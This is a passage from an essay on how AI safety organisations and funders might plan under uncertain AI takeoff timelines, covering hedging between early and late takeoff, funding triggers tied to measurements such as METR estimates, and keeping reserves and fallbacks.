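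Work for an early takeoff can also keep some of its value if takeoff comes late. Forethought notes that research aimed at the next two years builds a community that can move on to other problems. Work for a late takeoff is less likely to help if takeoff comes early. A ten-year training programme, for example, does almost nothing for a takeoff in 2027. But people who put off such a programme until they are sure takeoff will be late may lose years they can't get back.

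Other measures are too costly to take before they are needed, but people can prepare them and decide in advance what would trigger them. It is better to tie such plans to measurements than to the latest forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's forecasts became much shorter again in November. There were reasons for each change, but an organisation that rewrote its plans every time would have done so three times within a year.

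Measurements can mislead too. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled but wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so one high reading shouldn't be enough to trigger an expensive plan. For example, a foundation might keep a third of its money in reserve and agree to release it if two independent assessments found that AI had tripled the pace of progress at a leading company. It would choose the projects and sign the contracts beforehand so the money could go out within weeks.

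The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for a response. In the OpenBrain story, superintelligence arrives less than a year after AI research is automated. A government that needed a year to respond would therefore have to act on an earlier sign, such as AI leading half of the research at one company, and accept that it might sometimes act unnecessarily.

Finally, a plan needs a fallback. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it fails unless everything happens in 2027. Small changes in how quickly progress accelerates can move the date by years. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were studying the same evidence on when AI would fully automate coding, but Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that full automation would not happen until after October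 2070.

A safety organisation that expects takeoff in 2027 could therefore move its best people to urgent work while keeping enough money to operate until 2030 and training a few newcomers. If takeoff comes in 2027, the organisation will have done a little less work in the most important year because it kept a reserve. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, it will still have staff and savings, and others will still have a reason to listen to it, provided it told them takeoff was possible in 2027 and never promised a date.
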